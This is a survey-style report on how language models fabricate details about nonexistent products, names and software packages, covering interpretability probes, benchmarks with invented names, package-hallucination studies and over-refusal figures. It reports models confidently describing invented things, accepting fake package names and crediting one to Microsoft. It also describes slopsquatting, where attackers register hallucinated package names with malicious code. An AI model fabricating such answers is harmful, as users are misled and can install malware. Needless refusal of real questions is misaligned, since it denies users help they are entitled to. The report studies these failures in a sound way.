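Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible token. The researchers subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin means that the model is more likely to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Averaged across models, 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

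The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components and trained the gates to make the margin high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones. Next they applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. A median of 5.2% of components had gates that resisted the pressure, and the researchers call these components the commit-abstain circuit.

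Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. Even when the model finally abstained, the push towards an answer grew through about the first 80% of the layers before the abstaining components reduced it. These components were often too weak to prevent an answer. Amplifying them a thousandfold still left some unanswerable questions answered, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

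A small separate network that took the circuit's activity as input made better decisions than the model did. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it cut wrongful abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The combined score therefore loses information that the separate components contain. However, none of these benchmarks tests invented names. The questions with missing documents are more like asking a shop's chatbot for a price that isn't in its files than asking about a fictional product.

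### Familiar names and real things

All of these signals depend on what the model has learned, and a model can fail to recognize something real. Ferrando and colleagues drew their unknown names from Wikidata, so the names belonged to real players, films, cities and songs. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the unknown-name features were active more often on these too. Galeone and colleagues found that one component in Gemma 2 2B separated obscure real things from common ones almost as well as it separated invented things from real ones.

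In Brzezinka's test, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 81% of obscure real athletes and 64% of invented ones before any steering. With 42 names in each group, the difference could be chance, but the results show no sign that the model was more likely to answer when the person existed.

A familiar name doesn't prove that a product exists either. Apple announced a charging mat called AirPower in 2017 and cancelled it before selling any. A model may have read thousands of pages about it, and could easily recognize the name but still give a wrong answer about where to buy one.

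Some abstentions may not reflect familiarity. Kazei's 784 questions included obscure facts from before Qwen3-1.7B's cutoff and recent ones from after it. The model abstained 147 times, always on the recent questions, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It answered every question about the obscure older facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong. A model like this might decline to discuss a phone described as new this year but invent a price for an obscure older one.

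### What this means for training

If the signal is already present after pretraining, abstention fine-tuning may only have to connect it to the answer, rather than teach the model which names it knows. Llama 3.2 1B is an encouraging case, since it abstained on every invented name in Galeone and colleagues' small test, even though its detection and refusal directions were also nearly at right angles. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. That training could explain the behaviour, but nobody has isolated its effect on invented names.

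Developers still have to judge the training by the model's answers, because a probe can detect unfamiliar names perfectly in a model that still fabricates answers. The training examples should probably include invented products from famous companies, because the familiar brand might otherwise keep the model from refusing. Training the model to answer "X does not exist" whenever a name is unfamiliar would teach it to deny that real but obscure products exist.

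Another option is to read the signal with a probe, without changing the model's behaviour. Brzezinka proposes using a probe to trigger a search for unfamiliar names before the model writes anything. This avoids the problem of control, and flagging a real product by mistake leads only to an unnecessary search. But the probe would miss cases like Karpathy's paper, where the name is familiar and the fact is not. In Brzezinka's comparison, methods that examined finished answers predicted errors better on average, but they can't be used until the model has answered. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, and companies that use a closed model through an API usually don't have it.

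## How is this tested with invented names, and how do models score?

A tester without access to a model's activations can ask it about something that doesn't exist. If the answer contains any details about that thing, the model must have made them up. The hard part is finding thousands of names that sound real but belong to nothing. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) has 62,411 of them, nearly all technical terms and events. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has fewer names but includes shops and product brands. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, provides hallucination rates for the newest models, but all its questions are about real things. Models can't search the web in any of these tests.

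### Making names that belong to nothing

Jung and Gonen invented technical terms from lists of real medical, scientific and legal ones. They split words at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the pieces, making "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". Then they replaced half the words in a real term with invented words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Sometimes they used a real word as the replacement, as in "hemophilia lymphoma".

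Names of events and creative works tend to combine a stock phrase with a distinctive one. The researchers counted two- and three-word phrases in lists of real names, treated the frequent ones as stock and the rarer ones as distinctive, and recombined them. The invented names include "Methods in Intelligent Human", for a conference, and the more convincing "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

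This produced 109,573 candidates, some of which turned out to be real. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents and more than 2.6 trillion tokens that developers use to train language models. They tried four ways of capitalizing each name and threw out every name with any match, which removed 28% of the candidates. Of the rejected names, 83% appeared at least three times, so most were not chance matches. Someone who recombined product names without such a check would probably test models on many real products. After thinning out overused stock phrases, the researchers had 36,901 terms and 25,510 names of events, works and places.

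Models gave free-form answers to four kinds of question about each invented name: whether it exists, what it means or is, when it appeared or happened, and where. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its instructions define abstention to include expressing doubt, asking for context and pointing out a problem with the question, so "X does not exist" also counts. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions about invented names that got any other kind of reply.

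To check the judge, four people labelled 120 replies. The researchers compared the judge with each person on how well they agreed with the other three, and the judge passed all four comparisons. But the judge decides only whether a reply abstains, and an abstention can still contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions themselves and found false or made-up claims about related things in 11. Those claims don't count towards the hallucination rate.

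### Asking whether it exists and asking what it is

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a name exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. The rates for questions about dates and places were about 22% and 29%. Individual models differed widely. Across all four kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 7.3% and Gemma 3 12B had a rate of 73.3%.

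Larger and commercial models answered questions about a smaller set. The table gives hallucination rates for some of these models on 1,200 invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
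| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 31.7% | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 9.0% of the invented names when asked directly whether they existed, but described 30.8% of them when asked what they were. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the widest gap between the two kinds of question. It rarely answered that an invented festival or strike existed, but gave a location four times in five when asked where one took place.

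Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presupposes that the thing exists. This is probably right for most of these models, but presupposition can't be the whole explanation. "When did X take place?" presupposes existence at least as strongly as "What is X?", yet the six open models did better on it. Jung and Gonen suggest that a loose question allows many plausible answers, whereas a question about a date requires a specific one. Llama 3.1 8B also did worse on the direct question than on dates, with a rate of 10.0% on the direct question and 1.4% on dates over the whole collection.

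The low rates on direct questions may also make the models look better than they are. A model that answered "no" to everything would get a perfect score on invented names, so those scores alone can't show that a model recognizes what is real. Some of the direct questions ask only whether the model has heard of X, and a model can honestly answer "no" to those without denying that X exists.

Customers usually ask questions that presuppose a product exists, such as what a plan costs or how to cancel it. A company that tested its chatbot only with "Do you sell X?" could therefore get a result that is far too favourable. PhantomBench has no questions about prices. A price is as specific as a date, which might make models more careful, but it is also easy to guess from similar products.

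### Invented shops and brands

The HalluLens test of nonexistent things has two parts. For one part, Bang and colleagues at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology mixed up the words in real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They checked the invented names against a species database and a list of 250,000 medicines, and kept 2,000 of each kind.

For the other part, the researchers had language models invent businesses, events and product brands. The prompts specified, for example, a kind of shop and one of 90 cities, or one of 25 kinds of product. The researchers searched the web for each name to confirm that it didn't exist. Typical questions asked for a description of the printer from the "JetPrintIMIO" brand, or for information about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. All of the example questions assume that the named thing exists.

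Scores depend on which model invents the names. Models often correctly identified names they had generated as invented, and Mistral Nemo did best on its own names. Names from Llama 3.1 405B were harder to identify as invented, even for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles. Replacing one of these three models with another didn't change the ranking of the models being tested.

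A judge model decided whether each reply treated the thing as real, and it agreed with people on 94.8% of 440 sampled replies. The table's first two columns give the share of all invented names that each model treated as real. The last column gives the share of questions that each model declined to answer in a separate HalluLens test, which uses 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. All of these models date from 2024 and are long out of date.

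| Model | Invented businesses, events and brands | Invented species and medicines | Declined questions about real things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3% | 11.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 19.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.3% | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.4% | 69.1% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% | 48.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4% | 60.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8% | 66.9% | 20.0% |
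| GPT-4o | 18.7% | 65.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9% | 61.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.5% | 58.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 64.5% | 13.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.1% | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.0% | 94.7% | 7.8% |

Every model treated invented species and medicines as real more often than invented shops, events and brands. Rates also varied within those groups. GPT-4o's was 22% for medicines but 91% for bacteria. The rate for one kind of name is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, and a test of festivals or diseases can't show how often a model would describe a nonexistent phone plan.

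A model can do well in the first column by declining often, even when the question is about something real. The four models that invented least about businesses, events and brands also declined more than half of the questions about real things, as the last column shows. One column can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the Wikipedia questions asked for precise facts that a model might well not have known, and in that case it was right to decline. Qwen2.5 14B appears to be an exception, as it was rarely fooled and rarely declined, but 78% of the answers it gave to the Wikipedia questions were wrong.

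### Size, reasoning and training

Larger models don't reliably fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on questions about where an event took place fell steadily from 33% for the smallest model to 16% at 14 billion weights, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 4% at 8 billion weights to 36% at 70 billion.

The Llama comparison mixes size with version, however, because Jung and Gonen compared version 3.1 of the small model with version 3.3 of the large one. Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70 billion weights, and the newer one mistook twice as many invented businesses, events and brands for real ones. It also declined far fewer questions about real things. Within version 3.1, the largest model was fooled least. So something in the later training probably accounts for much of the jump between the two Llama models, though that doesn't explain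 the Qwen result. Newer models aren't reliably better either, since Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight combinations of question and name type in PhantomBench.

The two reasoning models that Jung and Gonen tested, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well on direct questions and badly on the rest. Neither had a matching version without reasoning, so something else in their training could be the cause. Letting GPT-OSS 20B reason for longer seemed to help, as its rate on questions about places fell from 80% to 68%. But at the longer setting it finished only about half of those answers before reaching the length limit, and the researchers scored only the finished ones. If it tended to run out of space on the names that confused it most, part of the improvement comes from leaving those answers out.

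Training a model on texts from a company's field doesn't always make it better at telling which of the field's terms are real. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma, hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for a general Gemma of the same size. But two other specialized models did worse than the general models they were built on. BioMistral, a medical model, hallucinated 76% of the time, compared with 67% for its base model, and SaulLM, a legal model, 90%, compared with 64%. Jung and Gonen didn't establish what MedGemma's developers did differently.

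### Why a low hallucination rate isn't enough

The Gemma 2 models refuse to give information about any medicine, real or not, so Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their replies and recorded an error rate of 0% on invented medicines.

Suppose a tester asks three models what each of 200 products does, where 100 of the product names are invented and 100 are real. The hallucination rate is measured only on the invented names. Selectivity is the abstention rate on invented names minus the abstention rate on real ones.

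| Model | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on real names | Hallucination rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0% | 0 points |
| B | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 10% | 30 points |
| C | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 20% | 75 points |

Model A always abstains, so it has the best possible hallucination rate, but its selectivity is 100% − 100% = 0. A model that never abstained would also score zero. Model A ranks best and Model C worst on hallucination rate, and the order is reversed on selectivity.

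Whether Model C is the right choice depends on what people ask and how much harm each error does. If 900 of every 1,000 questions concern real products, B fabricates 10 answers and abstains on 540 real products, while C fabricates 20 and abstains on 45. Choosing B avoids 10 fabrications but adds 495 abstentions about real products. That is worthwhile only if a fabrication does about 50 times as much harm as an unhelpful reply, which might be true for a medicine but hardly for a pair of headphones.

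Selectivity doesn't measure whether the answers about real products are correct, and it counts an abstention against the model even when the model doesn't know the answer. On real names, a tester should also count denials separately, which the PhantomBench judge doesn't do.

Jung and Gonen compared invented names with real ones, which they called common if they appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and rare if they appeared no more than 15 times. Most models abstained much more on invented names than on common ones. But the three that abstained most on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Some of the abstentions on common names were sensible, because many real concepts have no particular date or place.

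The results for rare names are less encouraging. Jung and Gonen calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question and name type. The rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those on rare real names, but only 0.306 with those on common names. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise and fall together perfectly.) Jung and Gonen see this as good news for researchers, who can use invented names to study how models handle obscure real ones. But it is a problem for someone asking whether a product exists, because it suggests that the models and questions that produce caution about invented things also produce it about obscure real things. Some models being more cautious in general could explain part of the correlation, though that alone should have raised the correlation with common names too. The correlation also doesn't show that the two rates are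 equal, so models may still distinguish invented names from rare ones to some extent.

### AA-Omniscience and what its percentages are out of

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and every question has a real answer. One, for example, asks which type of error JavaScript gives when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is

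incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. It isn't comparable with the rates from PhantomBench or HalluLens, which are calculated over all questions about invented names.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*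 results page lists 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, so the rate may depend on the effort setting as well as the model.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test at maximum effort, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% in 2025, but it answered only 39% correctly, so it got about half of all questions wrong.

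The formula also favours models that can answer few questions correctly and often decline. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model with only about a billion weights can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined nearly all of them. The net score doesn't fully solve this. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on everything would have scored 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested in 2025. The best of those models scored 4.8. The top score is now 67, on a harder set of questions, so a model that always abstained would rank far below the leaders.

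A model can have a lower rate without knowing less. In September 2026, before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was no lower.

AA-Omniscience tests factual questions in general, and its results are more relevant to claims about a product's features than to claims that a product exists. It contains no invented software, so it can't show whether a model that declines to guess a software limit it doesn't know would also decline to describe software that doesn't exist. Its instructions also invite models to abstain, which customers seldom do. Moon's small models abstained far more often when given such permission, so models may guess more often in ordinary use than AA-Omniscience suggests.

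### From invented names to real products

A name missing from a corpus may still belong to something real. Dolma contains text only up to 2023, and Jung and Gonen's search could miss a different spelling. They made two further checks on a set of 2,260 names. A model with web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had a variant in Dolma that might mean the same thing. Leaving those names out barely changed the hallucination rates.

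Errors of this size matter more when the names are used to train a model. If web search would flag the same share of the full collection, nearly 2,900 examples could teach the model to deny that something real exists. The risk is greater for small businesses, since a search can't rule out, for example, a new bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. If that shop existed, a model that correctly said so would be marked as fabricating. Tests of software packages largely avoid this problem by checking every name against a registry.

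Some invented names also look less like names than real ones do. Two people rated a sample on a five-point scale from generic phrase to specific name. Invented events and works averaged 2.6 and rare real ones 3.6, but there was no clear difference for technical terms. This could raise or lower the scores. "Hemophilia lymphoma" reads almost like a description, and a model that explains it as a lymphoma in someone with haemophilia has arguably interpreted the phrase rather than invented a disease. You usually can't work out what a product is from the parts of its name.

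Invented names in a test may be easier to spot than the mistaken names customers use. When asked for meanings, the six open models hallucinated on an average of 47% of made-up diseases like "hemophilia lymphoma", but only 22% of a set of made-up medical words that included "Airsicol" and "Clutterine". Combinations of familiar words seem harder to recognize as invented than coined words. Models also fabricated slightly more often about names that closely resembled a real one, although the correlation was only 0.21. Customers who misremember a product's name typically produce a near miss made of familiar words, so a test full of names like "JetPrintIMIO" could understate how often their mistakes would fool a model.

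Commercial products make up a small part of these tests. PhantomBench has no category for them, though some of its medical words sound like drug brands. HalluLens has 2,000 invented medicines, but only 150 of the 1,950 names in its other part are product brands, and its main results don't give a separate rate for those brands. Neither test includes invented products from real companies, such as the hypothetical Lego Brickharp, or invented features of real services, such as the one ChatGPT misled Soundslice's users about.

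## How often do coding models recommend packages that do not exist?

Researchers can measure how often coding models recommend nonexistent packages without inventing any package names themselves. They give a model ordinary programming tasks and look up every package it mentions. A package that no registry for that language lists is called a package hallucination. The largest study of 2024 models found that hallucinations accounted for about 5% of package mentions by commercial models and 22% by open ones. A 2026 repeat with five newer models found rates of 3.6–5.0%. These rates can shift by several percentage points depending on what researchers count.

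### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested three OpenAI models and 13 open ones. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. The other half were programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, which gave 576,000 code samples.

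Code doesn't always show which packages it needs, and only 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers also asked each model to list the packages its code required and, separately, the packages that would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the lists of PyPI or npm packages they had downloaded in January 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26% and 36%.

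The requests for lists may have raised these rates. They required the reply to begin with a package name, so the model had no permitted way to indicate that its code needed no package.

To test whether the invented package names were random errors, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The 16 models mostly invented different names, and 81% of the names were each produced by only one model. Few were simple misspellings, since only 13% were within two characters of a real package's name and almost half differed from every real name by six or more. About 9% of the names invented for Python packages belonged to real JavaScript packages.

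Models could often spot these names when asked about them directly. The researchers asked four models whether real and invented names were valid Python packages, and three were right more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most of the names valid. Most models in PhantomBench likewise did better on direct questions.

### The 2026 replication

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. The table shows the share of package mentions that named nonexistent packages. The last row gives Spracklen and colleagues' results for GPT-4 Turbo, with an overall rate calculated from their counts.

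| Model | Both languages | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024 study) | 3.76% | 3.59% | 4.00% |

Churilov concludes that the new models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, although all five did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and better in JavaScript. Churilov also concludes that open models have caught up, but tested only one, DeepSeek V3.2.

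Some of that difference may come from the method. Churilov took package names from the install commands and import statements in the responses instead of asking the models for lists. The results for Stack Overflow questions also reversed. In 2024 most models invented more packages for these questions than for tasks based on package descriptions, but in 2026 all five invented fewer. Many Stack Overflow questions need no extra package, so a model that had to name one anyway would be more likely to make a mistake.

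The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. None of the five is among today's strongest models, and the tests didn't cover coding agents that can search a registry or try to install a package.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). More than half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same tutorials and forum posts, or that they apply a naming convention too widely.

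There is no comparable figure for ordinary products, since most have no registry. But the package results show that models can introduce nonexistent things when the user hasn't mentioned any.

### How correct code gets counted as an invention

A package's import name can differ from its name on the registry. For example, programs import scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, as `sklearn`. If a tester looks up an import name on PyPI and no package has that name, correct code will look like a hallucination.

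Earlier versions of Churilov's paper contained this mistake and reported rates of 4.62–6.10%. Correcting it, along with some smaller errors, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists used in the check, and 44 were strings that are not valid package names in any registry. The number of names shared by all five models fell from 127 to 104.

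An import name in an install command still counts as a mistake, because the command would install whatever someone had registered under that name. Churilov therefore excluded an import name only if the models never used it in an install command.

Churilov replaced the old lists by looking up each remaining name on the live registries in November 2026, using two methods and repeating the check at least 12 hours later. Some packages had appeared since April, so Churilov used their creation dates to work out whether they had existed when the models named them.

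The correction for import names covered only Python and used a table of about 1,157 common names, so some errors probably remain. Four of the shared JavaScript names are parts of Ember, a framework for building web applications. One of them, `@ember/service`, is included in Ember's main package and can't be installed separately, but importing it in an Ember program is correct. Some of the 148 mentions of these four names may therefore be correct code.

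The standard library, the modules that come with a programming language, can cause a similar error. Python's `os` and `math` modules work without installation and aren't on PyPI. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small open models to recommend packages. Under the models' usual settings, 24.7% of their Python recommendations were invented, but counting standard-library modules as inventions raised the figure to 32.3%. The overcount reached 9.4 percentage points when the models reviewed and revised their own answers, one of several defences tested.

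Djire and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated their rates by counting standard-library modules as invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues describe checking names only against registry lists, so their Python figures may be too high. Churilov's figures don't have this problem, because none of the names that the earlier versions had counted as invented was a standard-library module. Python code imports these modules constantly, so an earlier step had presumably already treated them as valid.

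The problem was worse in a study of Rust, whose packages are called crates. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and found that 22% of crate mentions matched no known crate. But they also report that 45% of these mentions referred to real modules incorrectly, for example by leaving out part of the path. Those are programming errors rather than invented packages, and excluding them would lower the rate to roughly 12%.

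Even that figure may be too high. Five of the ten most common "invented" crates are the names of standard Rust types with a stray letter *t* in front. Several unrelated models are unlikely to have made that mistake hundreds of times, but a program that misread tab characters while extracting names could easily have produced it. Such an error might also help explain why the rate barely changed with model size. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, it was about 20% for both the smallest model, with half a billion weights, and the largest, with 32 billion. Djire and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models in the same family invented fewer packages.

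Errors in the other direction make the rates too low. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. A package with that name exists, but it is a machine learning package unrelated to oscilloscopes. The model had probably made up a plausible name that happened to be taken, and a registry check would count its answer as correct.

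### Rates per mention and rates per response

Suppose a model answers ten questions. One answer lists 20 packages, 15 of them invented, and the other nine each name one real package. Then 15 of the 29 package mentions are invented, or 52%, but only 10% of the responses contain an invented package. The 52% is the chance that a package name picked at random from the model's output is invented, and the 10% is how often a user will get an answer that includes an invented package.

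A third measure is the average of each response's invented share, which is 7.5% in this example. The choice of measure matters for models that produce long lists. In Djire and colleagues' tests, 63% of the Rust crates that Qwen 1.5B named were invented, but the average share per prompt was 40%.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. Of Churilov's five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per response. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and those responses can't contain an invented package. The last column of the table excludes them and is calculated from Churilov's rounded figures.

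| Model | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code | Invented package, among responses with usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |

With this correction, GPT-5.4-mini falls from first place to third. The correction is imperfect because the prompts the model answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it didn't. Some of its refusals may also have been appropriate, since some Stack Overflow questions don't call for code. Churilov ran this model with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better at its normal setting.

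### When the user supplies the name

In the studies by Spracklen and Churilov, the models usually chose the packages themselves. But users also ask about packages whose names they have misremembered or copied from another chatbot. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open models on 270 impossible programming requests, some of which asked for code that used an invented package. A good answer would point out that the package doesn't exist and perhaps suggest a real one. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

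| What the request named | Answers that went along with it |
|---|---|
| Invented JavaScript package | 94% |
| Invented Rust crate | 87% |
| Invented C header file | 76% |
| Invented Go module | 63% |
| Invented Python module | 63% |
| Invented Java API | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

Each row comes from at most 20 requests, so the exact percentages could easily change with different names. However, the gap between misspelled and invented names is large. A model can recognize and fix a typo if it has often seen the correct spelling, but a plausible invented name has no correct version to compare it with.

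Churilov and Dasu and colleagues both tested DeepSeek V3.2. Less than 3% of the JavaScript packages it mentioned in Churilov's test were invented, but it accepted all 22 of the invented JavaScript and Rust packages that Dasu and colleagues asked it to use. The low rates in the replication therefore don't show that a model will reject an invented package name from a user. Even the five largest models that Dasu and colleagues tested, with at least 80 billion weights, complied with 85% of these requests.

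MiniMax-M3, which did best overall, described one nonexistent JavaScript package as a Microsoft library for cleaning up user input. Developers who see a false attribution like this could be less likely to check that the package exists.

Small models show the same weakness. Djire and colleagues told the eight models they tested to install and use packages with invented names. Depending on the language, 47–77% of the packages Mistral 7B then named were invented, compared with 8–25% when it chose packages freely. *Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (Twist et al., 2025) showed that misspelled names and requests that mention future dates can also lead models to invent imports, according to Dasu and colleagues.

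The wording of a request seems to matter too. Across all of Dasu and colleagues' impossible requests, models went along with 64% of those that asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks could explain some of the gap. In about a fifth of the bad answers, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway.

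Some of the requests named an invented part of a real library, such as a header file that the cryptography library OpenSSL doesn't contain. Models also invent such parts when the request doesn't name one. MiniMax-M3 made up two methods in Java's standard library for a task it could have completed with real ones. A registry check won't catch these false claims about a library's features.

The study also included 91 similar tasks that the models could complete, such as using a real package in place of the invented one. Only one of 1,547 responses to these was a wrongful refusal. This suggests the models rarely deny that a real package exists, but the study didn't compare well-known packages with obscure ones.

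### Slopsquatting

Trying to install an invented package normally just produces an error message, unless an attacker has registered the name. In this attack, called slopsquatting, the attacker gives a model many programming tasks, notes which nonexistent packages it recommends, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. A developer who later follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code, which may run during installation. Willison (2025) traces the word "slopsquatting" to the Python developer Seth Larson. It is a play on typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelled names.

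The attack is cheap. Publishing on PyPI or npm is free, and Churilov spent about $1,160 on running the models. Names that a model repeats are the most useful to an attacker, and names that several models share can reach the users of all of them. However, an attacker can't register every shared name. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 shared JavaScript names. The other four are the Ember names, which only Ember can publish.

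An early experiment suggested that people would install such packages. The security researcher Bar Lanyado found a name that models repeatedly invented for a real tool and published a harmless package under it. Willison (2024) reports that the package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so we don't know how many of these downloads came from people following a model's advice.

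Churilov checked whether anyone had registered the names that the five models invented. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had become packages. One had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package that its publisher said was meant to reserve the name. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may be the work of researchers or people protecting the name. Churilov also didn't compare these names with similar ones that models don't suggest, so the 1.1% doesn't show that anyone chose a name because a model had invented it.

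In April 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket, then accidentally uploaded it to a public repository the next day. The list remained accessible until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. In the main comparison, people had registered none of the 87 published names and two of 101 similar unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points in the registration rate from publication. But the groups were small, and an archive containing the list had only 20 downloads, so a widely publicized list might have a different effect.

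At least 23 of the names that models suggest previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. In 13 of these cases, npm had replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, so a simple lookup would still find the name.

A developer needs to look up the package's name and also check who published it, how long it has existed, and whether it does what the model said.

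## What happens when the product is real but new or obscure?

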